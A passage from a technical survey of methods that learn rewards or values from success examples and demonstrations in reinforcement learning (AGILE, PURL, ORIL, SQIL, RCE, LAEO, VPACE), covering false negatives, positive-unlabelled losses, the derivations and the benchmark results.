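That version of GAIL already had another remedy, called actor early stopping, which keeps successes out of the negatives. It ends an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. On three simpler tasks, stopping by the true reward worked clearly better than stopping by the discriminator's score, which suggests that successes among the negatives do harm. But the low score with extra blocks shows that a discriminator can rely on irrelevant details even when few of its negatives are successes.

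### AGILE discards the suspicious negatives

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues had encountered the false-negative problem a year earlier, in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). Their method, AGILE, learns a single reward model for many tasks, each described by an instruction. Each positive example pairs an instruction with a state that fulfils it, so AGILE needs success examples but no demonstrations. Each negative example pairs a state from the replay buffer with the instruction the agent was following at the time. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the discriminator's output is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

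At each update, AGILE ranks a batch of negatives by their current score, discards the highest as probable successes, and trains on the remaining fraction, ρ. Suppose 40% of the corridor agent's buffer is in cell 10, which has the highest score. With ρ = 25%, AGILE discards the top 75% of the states, including all those in cell 10, so cell 10 can keep a score of 1. If 80% of the buffer is in cell 10 instead, a few of those states remain and make up 20% of the negatives AGILE trains on. The score of cell 10 is then 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83, which still earns the reward.

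However, the ranking can't distinguish a success from a false positive, since both score high. VICE stops classifier exploitation by training on the states that AGILE discards. Under AGILE with ρ = 25%, a false positive may survive as long as the agent spends less than 75% of its time in such states. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that a small ρ may remove the most informative negatives, and recommend tuning it for each task.

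Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in a five-by-five grid with coloured blocks and 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. With ρ = 25%, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, but it was also trained to predict rewards. Without that extra training, the true-reward agent had more difficulty learning the task than AGILE's agent. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that false positives helped AGILE early on. The reward model mistakenly rewarded more failures at first than it did as it improved, so the agent could earn some reward before it had mastered the task.

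When AGILE kept more than 25% of the states as negatives, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps, and the reward model's accuracy declined too. The timing fits the false-negative explanation, because performance declined only after the agent had become good at the task.

AGILE's reward also remained useful after training, whereas GAIL's ideal discriminator ends up giving 0.5 everywhere. Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, which cut the trained agent's success rate on instructions about red squares from 98% to 52%. Further training with the old reward model frozen raised it to 69.3%. The method needed a lot of data, though. With 8,000 examples the agent reached about 60%, and the best results took about 130,000 examples, or roughly 130 per instruction.

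### Measuring the damage

Changing ρ changes both the number of false negatives and the kind of real failures that the discriminator sees. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) isolated the false negatives by using the true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and removing only those from the negatives. The agent never saw the true reward. They call this oracle filtering and use it only for diagnosis, because there is no need to learn a reward when the true one is available.

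In the tests, an agent followed written instructions in simulated rooms and saw only the cells in front of it. The discriminator classified whole episodes, because some instructions depend on where an object was at the start. The table gives success rates for the smallest set of demonstrations, about 2,000 to 5,500 per task.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object by its location | Put one object next to another |
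|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| GAIL with fake conditioning | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Oracle filtering raised GAIL's success rate by about 40 percentage points on every task, which is the strongest evidence that false negatives can ruin adversarial training. The gap was smaller with 64 times as many demonstrations. GAIL then reached 95–99% success, probably because a discriminator can't easily memorise the quirks of hundreds of thousands of recordings. It can much more easily memorise those of the few dozen examples a user might have.

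Fake conditioning, in the last row, is a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. It pairs each of the agent's episodes with a different instruction, chosen at random. If the agent was told to go to the yellow key and did so, the episode becomes an example of failing to go to the red ball, and that label is almost certainly correct. Lee and colleagues later created failures for their robot videos in much the same way. In the tests above, a second discriminator also learned to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

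The agent's own episodes are still important training data. When the program swapped instructions only on the expert's episodes, with no second discriminator, the success rate on the hardest task was 53.1% with the full set of demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for plain GAIL. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited a discriminator that had never trained on its behaviour, a weakness that fixed classifiers share. Fake conditioning also requires several tasks, so someone who wants to teach a single task, such as opening a drawer, has to invent others and collect examples of them.

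### Leaving the agent's states unlabelled

In 2019, Xu and Denil proposed the more general remedy of treating the agent's states as unlabelled. Their method, positive-unlabelled reward learning (PURL), needs only the share of these states that are successes, called the class prior η, and doesn't decide which ones they are.

If the program knew which states were failures, it could train a classifier D with the usual loss:

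L = η E_success[−log D(s)] + (1 − η) E_failure[−log(1 − D(s))]

Here E is an average over the states named beside it. The first average can come from the user's examples. The second seems out of reach, but the replay buffer is a mixture of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η. The average of any quantity x over the buffer is therefore

E_buffer[x] = η E_success[x] + (1 − η) E_failure[x]

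Setting x = −log(1 − D(s)) and rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − η) E_failure[−log(1 − D)] = E_buffer[−log(1 − D)] − η E_success[−log(1 − D)]

The program can estimate both terms on the right, so the loss becomes

L = η E_examples[−log D] + E_buffer[−log(1 − D)] − η E_examples[−log(1 − D)]

Apart from the weight η, the first two terms are the ordinary discriminator loss, which treats everything in the buffer as a failure. The third term subtracts the penalty that the second term wrongly adds for successes in the buffer.

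Let p₊(s) be the share of the examples that are in state s, and q(s) the share of the buffer. At each state the loss contributes

−η p₊(s) log D(s) − (q(s) − η p₊(s)) log(1 − D(s))

and the best output is

D(s) = η p₊(s) / q(s)

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that a stored state s is a success, which a success classifier should estimate. An ordinary balanced discriminator outputs p₊/(p₊ + q) instead. In the corridor, all the examples are in cell 10, and the two methods give that cell the following scores.

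| Share of the buffer in cell 10 | Ordinary balanced classifier | Positive-unlabelled, η = 0.2 | Positive-unlabelled, η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 1 | 1 (η too high) |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When 40% of the buffer is in cell 10, the ordinary classifier gives that cell a score of 0.71. The positive-unlabelled classifier gives it the correct score of 1 if η is 0.4, but only 0.5 if η is 0.2. If η always matched the true share of successes in the buffer, the score would stay at 1 as the agent improved. If η stays fixed, the score still falls as the agent improves, and it can end up lower than under the ordinary method.

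The derivation also assumes that the user's examples are a random sample of the successes in the buffer, which is often false. Suppose the user whose images show 80 objects on a high shelf and 20 on a low one has a robot whose stored states are 20% successes on the high shelf and 20% successes on the low shelf. Even with the correct η of 0.4, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2/0.2, or 0.4, for the low shelf. It gives 1.6 for the high shelf, but the classifier can output at most 1. Half of the robot's successes therefore score below 0.5, because the low shelf accounts for a larger share of the robot's successes than of the user's examples.

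### When the loss falls below zero

The subtracted term causes problems when the network is flexible and there are few examples. Suppose the network memorises the five success photographs and outputs almost exactly 1 for them. Then −log(1 − D) is huge for those photographs, and subtracting it pushes the loss towards minus infinity. The network can also score every photograph in the buffer near zero, including those that show successes. The loss is then excellent even though the classifier can only recognise the five photographs it memorised.

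Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, had found both the problem and a remedy outside reinforcement learning. The last two terms together stand for the penalty on failures, which can't be negative. If their sum drops below zero, the network must be overfitting. The corrected loss therefore puts a floor under the sum:

L = η E_examples[−log D] + max(0, E_buffer[−log(1 − D)] − η E_examples[−log(1 − D)])

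In practice, when the sum falls too far below zero in a training batch, the program takes a step that raises it again. (Where Xu and Denil write this loss out for GAIL, the demonstrations and the agent's data have swapped places inside the maximum.)

Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. Without the floor, the training loss went below zero and the error on new images stopped falling. With the floor, the final error was lower than that of a network trained on 100 labelled positives and 50 labelled negatives. Unlabelled data can therefore help more than a few labelled negatives, at least when the class prior is known, as it was here.

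The floor doesn't protect against an η that is too high. If η is 0.4 but only 20% of the corridor buffer is in cell 10, the sum is negative even for a perfect classifier. The corrective step then raises the sum, partly by increasing the scores of the other cells, and the classifier starts to label failures as successes.

### PURL on walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the method in simulation on a two-legged walker and on an arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The discriminator saw only camera images, while the policy received exact positions, so any failure was more likely to be due to the reward. They had 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. As in GAIL, every state in a demonstration counted as a positive, including those before the task was done. η is therefore the share of the buffer that resembles any part of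 a successful attempt, which is harder to guess than the share of finished tasks.

All versions of GAIL learned to walk nearly as well as the expert. On the lifting task, GAIL without precautions overfitted from the start and learned nothing useful. Random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness, made it work, but the non-negative positive-unlabelled version learned faster and came close to the expert. On the stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps even with the altered images. The positive-unlabelled version did much better, but it also fell short of the expert.

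Xu and Denil also tested both discriminators on demonstrations that neither had trained on. As training on the lifting task went on, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of these, but kept accepting its own training demonstrations. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted all of both sets, and both discriminators rejected nearly all of a separate set of failures. These results support the claim that GAIL had memorised its examples. Xu and Denil suggested trying the same loss on image generators, where even the best outputs are labelled as fakes, and *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (2020) develops that idea.

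PURL can also be used to prevent reward delusion in models trained on states with known numerical rewards. In the walking task, such a model rewarded the agent for holding a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the reward stayed high after the arm dropped the banana, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the agent learned to hide all the objects from the camera.

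Here PURL trains the discriminator to recognise states in which the reward model is reliable, using the labelled states as positives and the agent's states as unlabelled data. If the discriminator's output is 0.5 or less, PURL sets the reward to zero. This removed the false rewards. For instance, the agent stopped receiving them as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. On the lifting task, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. However, PURL would also withhold the reward from a real success that looked unlike anything in the labelled data.

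A common alternative is to train several reward models from different random starting weights and use their lowest prediction, in the hope that at least one will give an unfamiliar state a low reward. On the walking task, this worked better than a single model at first, but the policy later deteriorated because it reached states where none of the models was reliable, which can happen when models trained on the same data make the same mistakes.

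### A class prior that keeps changing

The results depended on η. On the lifting task, a low value made the discriminator reject everything, including successes, and a high value made it accept everything, which is consistent with the corridor calculation. Xu and Denil found 0.5 best for lifting and used 0.25 for walking and 0.7 for stacking. They chose these values by trying several, which is easy in a simulator, where the true reward is available. Someone with a physical robot would have to repeat the training for each value and judge the results by hand.

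Even a well-chosen fixed η can be right for only part of training, because the share of successes in the buffer starts near zero and rises as the agent improves. Xu and Denil acknowledge that keeping η fixed isn't strictly correct, and suggest a schedule or a running estimate as future work. They also report that the discriminator's acceptance rate on the agent's states approached η by the end of training. This is weak evidence that η was right, because the loss pushes the discriminator towards that rate.

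Kiryo and colleagues mention methods for estimating the class prior from positive and unlabelled data, but these can't distinguish a change in the agent's success rate from a change in what its successes look like unless they assume something about one of the two. A person could also label a random sample of stored states. If 20 out of 50 were successes, the estimate would be 40%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The person would have to repeat this throughout training, and early on 50 states might not include a single success.

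### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

The class prior stays fixed if the agent learns offline, from existing recordings only. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applies positive-unlabelled learning to this case. Its method, ORIL, trains a reward model on a few demonstrations and a large set of unlabelled episodes, uses the model to assign a reward to every stored step, and then trains a policy on the steps and their rewards.

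ORIL trains the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes but uses all of them to train the policy, because a reward model that had memorised the episodes as failures would give them all low rewards. The policy learns by critic-regularised regression (CRR), which works like behavioural cloning but imitates a stored action only if its estimated Q-value is higher than that of the policy's own choice. CRR can therefore imitate the good parts of a mediocre episode.

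Four tasks with a simulated arm had 8,000 episodes of data each, about a quarter of them successful. Between 161 and 298 of the successful episodes served as demonstrations, and the rest stayed unlabelled. ORIL's returns were 20–100% higher than behavioural cloning's. The table shows the average return for two of the tasks.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
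| Behavioural cloning, all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the rest, no reward model | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model without positive-unlabelled loss | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

ORIL outperformed the better form of cloning by about 20% on both tasks. Much of this lead came from the positive-unlabelled loss, since the same system did worse on both tasks without it. But ORIL closed less than a third of the gap between that form of cloning and training with the true reward on the sliding task, and about half of it on the stacking task.

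ORIL used η = 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the episodes were successful, so the value doesn't seem to need much precision. Another experiment supports this, in which the researchers doubled the data for four other simulated tasks by adding only poor episodes, which should roughly halve the true class prior. With η unchanged, ORIL's scores rose by 10% and 1% on two tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the others. Later offline work also uses positive-unlabelled learning. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) uses it only to pick out states that can safely be labelled failures, trains the final classifier on these, and reports little sensitivity to η. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the non-negative loss.

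### When an imperfect reward is good enough

ORIL still treats every frame of a demonstration as a success, although the task is not yet done in the early frames. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, tried to correct these labels on the same kind of arm tasks. Their time-guided method labels the frames of a demonstration as failures up to a certain time and as successes after it, and labels all frames of the unlabelled episodes as failures. To refine the labels, it splits the data in two, trains a classifier on each half, and uses each classifier's scores as new labels for the other half. Repeating this several times can correct early mistakes, because neither classifier relabels data it has memorised.

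With 181 to 371 demonstrations per task, the refined method was among the best on all four tasks and in several cases scored close to what training on the true reward achieved. Behavioural cloning reached between a third and two thirds of the true-reward score. When a person labelled individual frames, 16 to 47 labelled demonstrations per task were enough to come close to that score, provided that training also used the unlabelled episodes as failures. Without those episodes, the policy sometimes did no better than cloning.

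Some of those unlabelled episodes were successful, so this last method deliberately trains on false negatives. It probably worked because the false negatives were rare and their number couldn't grow. The recordings stop 20 steps after the task is done, so only a small share of the frames show a success. If that share is 5%, a balanced classifier still gives a success a score of 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 0.95. False negatives become a serious problem when the agent fills its own buffer with successes, as in VICE and GAIL.

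Konyushkova and colleagues also compared the accuracy of many reward models with the success of the policies trained on them. Very accurate models reliably produced good policies, but some inaccurate models did too, for instance on an object-insertion task. They conclude that offline reinforcement learning can work despite errors in the reward.

How well an agent learns from a learned reward depends on the learning algorithm. With the true reward, D4PG reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks and had some success on the others. With a learned reward, it failed on all four, while CRR still did well. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR is more robust because it uses the reward only to judge stored actions and otherwise imitates the data. A false positive can make it copy the wrong recording, but it has little chance to find new behaviour that exploits the error. An agent that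 trains online can try new behaviour at every step, so the finding doesn't show that a poor reward model is safe for online training.

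## Learning values from examples without a reward model, 2019 to 2024

The methods described so far train one network to score states and another to learn values from those scores, so errors in the scores carry over into the values. From 2019 on, researchers also tried training the value network directly on the examples. This means there is one fewer network to tune, but the value network makes its own errors, and an agent can exploit those too.

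### SQIL: constant rewards

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) makes three changes to an ordinary off-policy algorithm. It loads the demonstrations into the replay buffer with a reward of 1 for every step, stores the agent's own steps with a reward of 0 regardless of what they achieve, and draws each training batch equally from both. The name stands for soft Q imitation learning, after the maximum-entropy algorithm it builds on.

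Training replays the demonstrations from the start, so the agent can learn that a demonstrated state is valuable without reaching it. Temporal-difference learning then assigns a high value to a step that has a reward of 0 but leads to a demonstrated state, so an agent that has strayed can learn to return. Behavioural cloning trains only on the expert's states, so it doesn't teach the agent how to return.

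Reddy and colleagues tested this by starting the agent in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. In Car Racing, a game with image input, they started the car sideways to the track, and in Lunar Lander they started the spacecraft in a new position. The table shows average scores for Car Racing and success rates for Lunar Lander.

| Method | Car Racing, usual start | Car Racing, new start | Lunar Lander, usual start | Lunar Lander, new start |
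|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 88% | 89% |
| Behavioural cloning | 698 | −45 | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 | 93% | 67% |
| Expert | 704 | 480 | 89% | 93% |

Behavioral cloning matched SQIL from the usual start but failed from the new one. In Car Racing, GAIL did no better than random actions even from the usual start, so the comparison with it is less informative there. On two simulated running tasks, SQIL did about as well as GAIL.

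SQIL's result in Lunar Lander depended on the agent's own experience. The success rate from the new start fell to 12% without that experience and was 47% when experience from a random policy replaced it.

### What the theory of SQIL covers

The proof relates SQIL to a modified form of behavioural cloning. Let V(s) be the soft maximum of the Q-values in state s, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. For each demonstrated step, cloning minimises V(s) − Q(s,a), which makes the expert's action more probable. The modified form also penalises the reward that the Q-values imply, which is Q(s,a) − γV(s′):

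V(s) − Q(s,a) + λ (Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²

Completing the square turns this, up to a constant, into

λ (Q(s,a) − γV(s′) − 1/(2λ))² + V(s) − γV(s′)

The squared part is the ordinary temporal-difference error for a step with a constant reward of 1/(2λ), which corresponds to SQIL's reward of 1. On the agent's own steps, only the penalty applies, and this is the error for a reward of 0. If γ = 1, the remaining terms cancel between successive steps of a demonstration, leaving only the value of the starting state. SQIL is therefore the modified cloning method without the starting-state term.

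The missing term seems to matter in practice. When it was included, the success rate in Lunar Lander from the new start was 66%, compared with 89% without it, so the proof doesn't fully explain why SQIL works. Reddy and colleagues also did not prove that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, as GAIL is designed to do.

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, came closer to such a result for rewards of 1 and −1. They showed that these rewards minimise a bounded measure of the difference (a χ² divergence) between the expert's behaviour and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's. The reward that training implies is

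r(s,a) = (expert's frequency − agent's frequency) / (expert's frequency + agent's frequency)

This is 2D − 1, where D is GAIL's ideal discriminator. SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 don't fit the result exactly, because the result requires a negative reward for the agent. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) also reported subtle flaws in how SQIL learns. Their alternative trains a single Q-function on demonstrations and then calculates the reward from it as Q(s,a) − γV(s′). They proved that their objective has a single optimum when the sets of states and actions are finite.

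Constant rewards thus have much the same effect as a discriminator, including the false-negative problem. As successes fill the buffer, the average reward in cell 10 of the corridor falls towards 0.5, as the discriminator's score does under VICE. Reddy and colleagues acknowledged this decay and found that it did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled.

A reward of 0.5 is still enough to mark the goal in the corridor. With camera images, however, the network may again use the lighting to distinguish the user's photographs from the robot's, and give the robot's successes values near zero.

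### Giving SQIL success examples instead

A demonstrated step includes an action and a next state, but a success example has neither. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, fill the gap by drawing an action from the current policy and assuming that a success state leads back to itself. The network then learns towards two targets:

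success example s*: 1 + γQ(s*,a′)

agent's own step: γQ(s′,a′)

Ignoring the decay, this gives every cell in the corridor the same value as the true reward would. Ablett and colleagues also replaced the reward of 0 with −1, in line with the later theory, and found this improved performance.

Switching from demonstrations to success examples also changes the task, because the agent earns the reward only for finishing the task rather than at every step of the expert's route. If the demonstrations contain states without actions, an agent in the corridor can earn the reward in any of the ten cells, so it has little reason to continue to cell 10. Eysenbach and colleagues found that SQIL did worse with states from demonstrations than with success states. They suggest that SQIL, although designed for imitation, may be solving a version of the success-example problem.

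### RCE: classifying the future

SQIL's reward depends on who produced a step, not on an estimate of success. Eysenbach and colleagues instead began with the probability they wanted to maximise and derived a loss from it. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), estimates

F(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ P(the task is done k steps later)

F is the chance that the task is done at a randomly chosen future moment, where nearer moments are more likely to be chosen.

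Suppose a classifier C had the state-action pairs that later led to success as positives, and all the pairs in the buffer as negatives. If the positives are weighted by how common future success is overall, Bayes' rule gives the best possible output:

C(s,a) = F(s,a) / (F(s,a) + 1), and so C(s,a) / (1 − C(s,a)) = F(s,a)

The user can't supply these positives, because success examples show only the end of the task and not the states that led there. But F can be split into success now and success later:

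F(s,a) = (1 − γ) p(e=1|s) + γ E[F(s′,a′)]

Here a′ is the policy's action in the next state. Eysenbach and colleagues put this into the classifier's training objective and used Bayes' rule again to replace p(e=1|s) with an average over the success examples. Training then maximises the sum of three terms:

- (1 − γ) E_examples[log C(s,a)] raises the score of the success examples, with actions drawn from the current policy.
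- E_buffer[γ w log C(s,a)] raises the score of a stored step in proportion to w, the estimate of future success from the next state.
- E_buffer[log(1 − C(s,a))] lowers the score of everything in the buffer.

The weight comes from the classifier itself:

w = C(s′,a′) / (1 − C(s′,a′))

An ordinary discriminator has only the first and last of these terms. The middle term is a form of bootstrapping, which means learning from one's own current estimates, as in temporal-difference learning. Together, the two buffer terms give a stored step the label γw/(1 + γw) instead of 0. If w is 1 and γ is 0.9, the label is 0.47, so the agent's step into a success state no longer counts as a plain failure.

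At the optimum, the classifier satisfies

C(s,a) / (1 − C(s,a)) = (1 − γ) p(e=1|s) + γ E[C(s′,a′) / (1 − C(s′,a′))]

This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursive equation for Q-values, with C/(1 − C) as the Q-value and (1 − γ)p(e=1|s) as the reward. The program trains on the success examples instead of computing that reward.

### A slope that comes from the dynamics

Let cell 10 of the corridor be an absorbing state. With γ = 0.9, the ratio in cell 10 is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. In cell 9 the task isn't done, but a step right leads to cell 10, so the ratio is 0.9 × 1. For a policy that always steps right, the equation gives these results:

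| Cell | Ratio C/(1 − C) | Classifier output C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The ratio rises towards cell 10 whatever the cells look like, because it depends on which cells lead to which. In a maze, VICE's discriminator may give too high a score to a position separated from the goal only by a wall, but the ratio there is low if the way round is long. However, a VICE agent also learns values by temporal differences, and once it has found the goal, those values rise towards it too. RCE removes the separate reward network that could distort them.

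The slope can form only once the buffer contains a step from cell 9 into cell 10, a step from cell 8 into cell 9, and so on back to the start. These steps can come from different episodes or from another policy, because the method is off-policy. If the agent has never got past cell 4, no stored step connects its cells to the success examples, and an exact classifier gives all of those cells a ratio of zero. A neural network may still produce a slope by generalising from similar states, but that slope could mislead the agent, as in VICE. RCE therefore learns well from a first success but includes no method for finding one.

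The numbers in the table also assume that the loss includes the user's overall success rate, p(e=1), which appears in the derivation but not in the final loss. Omitting it multiplies every ratio by the same number, so it doesn't change which action is best. If 20% of the buffer is in cell 10, the ratios in cells 10, 9 and 8 become 5, 4.5 and 4.05. The ratios shrink as successes fill the buffer, the same decay seen in VICE and SQIL, but each cell's ratio remains 90% of the next cell's.

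### Which states did the user visit?

RCE's derivation makes the usual assumption that the user visited states as often as they appear in the agent's buffer. Eysenbach and colleagues also worked out the best policy under the least favourable visit frequencies p(s).

Let π(s) be the discounted share of its time that the agent spends in state s, and p₊(s) the share of the success examples in that state. By Bayes' rule, the agent's estimated success is proportional to

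Σ π(s) p₊(s) / p(s)

An opponent who wants to make this as small as possible chooses p(s) proportional to √(π(s) p₊(s)). That assigns many visits, and so a low success rate, to the examples on which the agent relies most. Substituting this choice gives

(Σ √(π(s) p₊(s)))² = (1 − H²/2)², where H² = Σ (√π(s) − √p₊(s))²

H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are equal and 2 when they don't overlap. The best policy against the opponent is therefore the one that comes closest to visiting success states in the same proportions as the examples.

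Suppose the user has 80 images of objects on a high shelf and 20 of objects on a low one, and the robot can spend all its time in these two success states. Its worst-case score is 0.8 if it uses only the high shelf, 0.2 if it uses only the low one, 0.9 if it uses both equally, and 1 if it uses them in the user's 80:20 ratio. If the robot doesn't know which shelf is more reliable, it does best to match the user's ratio, and VICE settles on the same ratio.

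The loss for RCE does not contain this worst-case objective. Eysenbach and colleagues link the two through a version of RCE that keeps collecting new data. If the agent spends every step in success states, in the same proportions as the examples, all those states have the same estimated success rate, so RCE gives no incentive to change the policy. Few agents can do this, since most start outside the success states. The argument also doesn't show that training would reach this point. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the result as quite weak.

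### What the proofs leave out

The convergence proof covers the tabular setting, in which the program stores a separate number for each state and action. In this setting, RCE's expected updates are the same as those of value iteration, a standard algorithm known to converge. Another proof shows that if the classifier is exact, a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action is at least as good as the previous policy.

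Both results assume that the stored experience is fixed and that the user's visits match the buffer. The experiments used neural networks and a growing buffer, so the proofs don't guarantee that training converges in that setting. They show that the method optimizes the right objective when its assumptions hold, which Reddy and colleagues did not establish for SQIL.

### Where RCE struggled

The classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated, so a ratio of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of success. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to the known miscalibration of Q-networks. The loss may also contribute, both because of the omitted factor and because nothing lowers the score of a success example until the buffer contains similar states, so its ratio can grow without limit. On one task, picking an object from a bin, Eysenbach and colleagues found the predictions too low and had to use the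 higher of two classifiers' outputs instead of the usual lower one.

RCE also fails when its examples are states from full demonstrations, because its loss treats every example as a state in which the task is done. Only the final states of a demonstration are therefore suitable examples.

RCE learned from camera images to reach for objects and to clear one off a table, but it and all the methods it was compared with failed on image versions of harder tasks, such as opening a drawer. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that temporal-difference learning is hard with such large inputs. A random, untrained network for processing the images often worked better than a trained one.

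RCE also depends on averaging two labels, one based on the next state and one based on the state ten steps later, so that information about success travels back faster. This averaging doesn't come from the derivation, but it greatly improved results on pushing an object and opening a drawer. The number of success examples mattered less. The main tests used 200 per task, but 20 were enough for pushing the object and one was enough for opening the drawer.

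RCE outscored SQIL in the original benchmark, but Ablett and colleagues later reran the comparison and found almost no difference when SQIL used multi-step returns and the same type of loss as RCE.

### LAEO: learning what follows from each action

In *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn only from existing recordings. Earlier methods for this setting, such as ORIL, train a reward model on the success examples and apply it to the recordings. Hatch and colleagues argue that this order should be reversed when examples are few and recordings plentiful, so their method, LAEO (learning to achieve examples offline), trains its model on the recordings and then applies it to the examples.

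The model f(s,a,g) learns to tell real futures from random ones. For each recorded state and action, a positive example g is a state that came later in the same recording, and a negative example is a state from anywhere in the data. By the density-ratio argument for classifiers, the best model satisfies

exp f(s,a,g) = P(g comes later | s,a) / P(g)

A result of 3 means that state g is three times as likely to follow this action as to turn up in a random draw. Hatch and colleagues make the same assumption about the user's visits as RCE, and show that averaging over the success examples then gives the Q-value, up to a constant:

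Q(s,a) ∝ E_examples[exp f(s,a,s*)]

LAEO needs neither a reward model nor temporal-difference learning. The policy maximises the Q-value while also imitating the recorded actions, so that it doesn't choose actions the model wasn't trained on.

The disadvantage is that the Q-values describe the policy that made the recordings. Suppose one action leads to a state from which that policy succeeded 30% of the time, although a better policy would always succeed. Another action leads to a state from which the recorded policy succeeded 50% of the time, and no policy could do better. LAEO chooses the second action. It improves on the recorded policy only once, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would then evaluate the improved policy and improve it again. Hatch and colleagues state that LAEO therefore doesn't guarantee the best policy.

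In most of their experiments they also averaged f instead of exp f, which can change the ranking of actions. Suppose there are two success examples. One action makes them 4 and 0.01 times as likely as they would be in a random draw, and another makes each 0.5 times as likely. The first action scores higher under the formula (2.0 against 0.5), but averaging f amounts to taking the geometric mean, which ranks the second higher (0.5 against 0.2). When there are several different ways to succeed, the practical version may therefore penalise an action that makes only one of them likely.

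Hatch and colleagues compared LAEO with two reward-model methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of which 45–50% were successful. One reward model used the ordinary classification loss and the other used Xu and Denil's positive-unlabelled loss. LAEO did clearly better on three tasks: opening a window, and pushing an object with either positions or images as input. The methods did about equally well on two reaching tasks and on closing a drawer. LAEO also matched or beat the others on three tasks where only 8–12% of the recordings were successful.

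Further tests on an image-based pushing task support the argument about data. LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, while the reward model with the ordinary loss did worse with fewer examples. As the number of recordings grew from about 4,000 to 300,000, LAEO kept improving and the reward-model method levelled off. When the gripper hid the object from the camera during the push, LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and the reward-model method in 33.9%.

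Part of the gap may come from the learning algorithm. ORIL originally used critic-regularised regression, which Konyushkova and colleagues had found robust to reward errors, but Hatch and colleagues used a different offline algorithm with both reward models. They also did not test LAEO against SQIL or RCE, which nobody had yet adapted to fixed recordings.

### VPACE: easier tasks on the way

An agent that practises online can have good examples and still never find the first success. Ablett and colleagues addressed this by adding easier tasks, each with its own success examples. For a robot arm that handles blocks, these tasks are reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Each task has its own policy and Q-function, and a scheduler switches between the policies several times within an episode. Every policy learns from all the stored experience. After training, the agent uses only the main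 task's policy. In the corridor, an extra task that succeeds at cell 5 would bring the agent halfway, and the main policy could explore from there.

The more varied experience from several policies also worsened the Q-network's overestimation of values, which became severe. With SQIL's rewards, no state can truly be worth more than a success state, because success earns the highest possible reward at every step. But a Q-network learns from its own estimates, so an error in one state can spread to others and grow. In a task of inserting a block into a slot, the network gave a higher value to nearly inserting the wrong block than to real success, so the agent nearly inserted the wrong block instead of completing the task. The agent was exploiting errors in the value function, much as agents had earlier exploited errors in a classifier.

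The full method, VPACE (value-penalized auxiliary control from examples), adds a penalty for impossible values:

λ E_buffer[max(Q(s,a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s,a), 0)²]

Q_max is the average value of the success examples, and Q_min is the return from receiving the lowest reward forever. With rewards of 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, Q_max is 10 and Q_min is 0. If the network gives cell 3 of the corridor a value of 12, the penalty pushes it back towards 10. The penalty can't correct a value of 9.5, which is also far too high. RCE doesn't need this penalty, because its labels for stored steps are always below the label of 1 for a success example.

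Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks, with 200 examples for each main and extra task, and on two tasks with a real arm. VPACE solved all of them consistently, while the methods without extra tasks were much less reliable on the hardest ones. Without the penalty, performance on the simulated block tasks declined as training went on, and two standard ways of restraining Q-values had no success when used in its place. On the other simulated tasks, the penalty made little difference.

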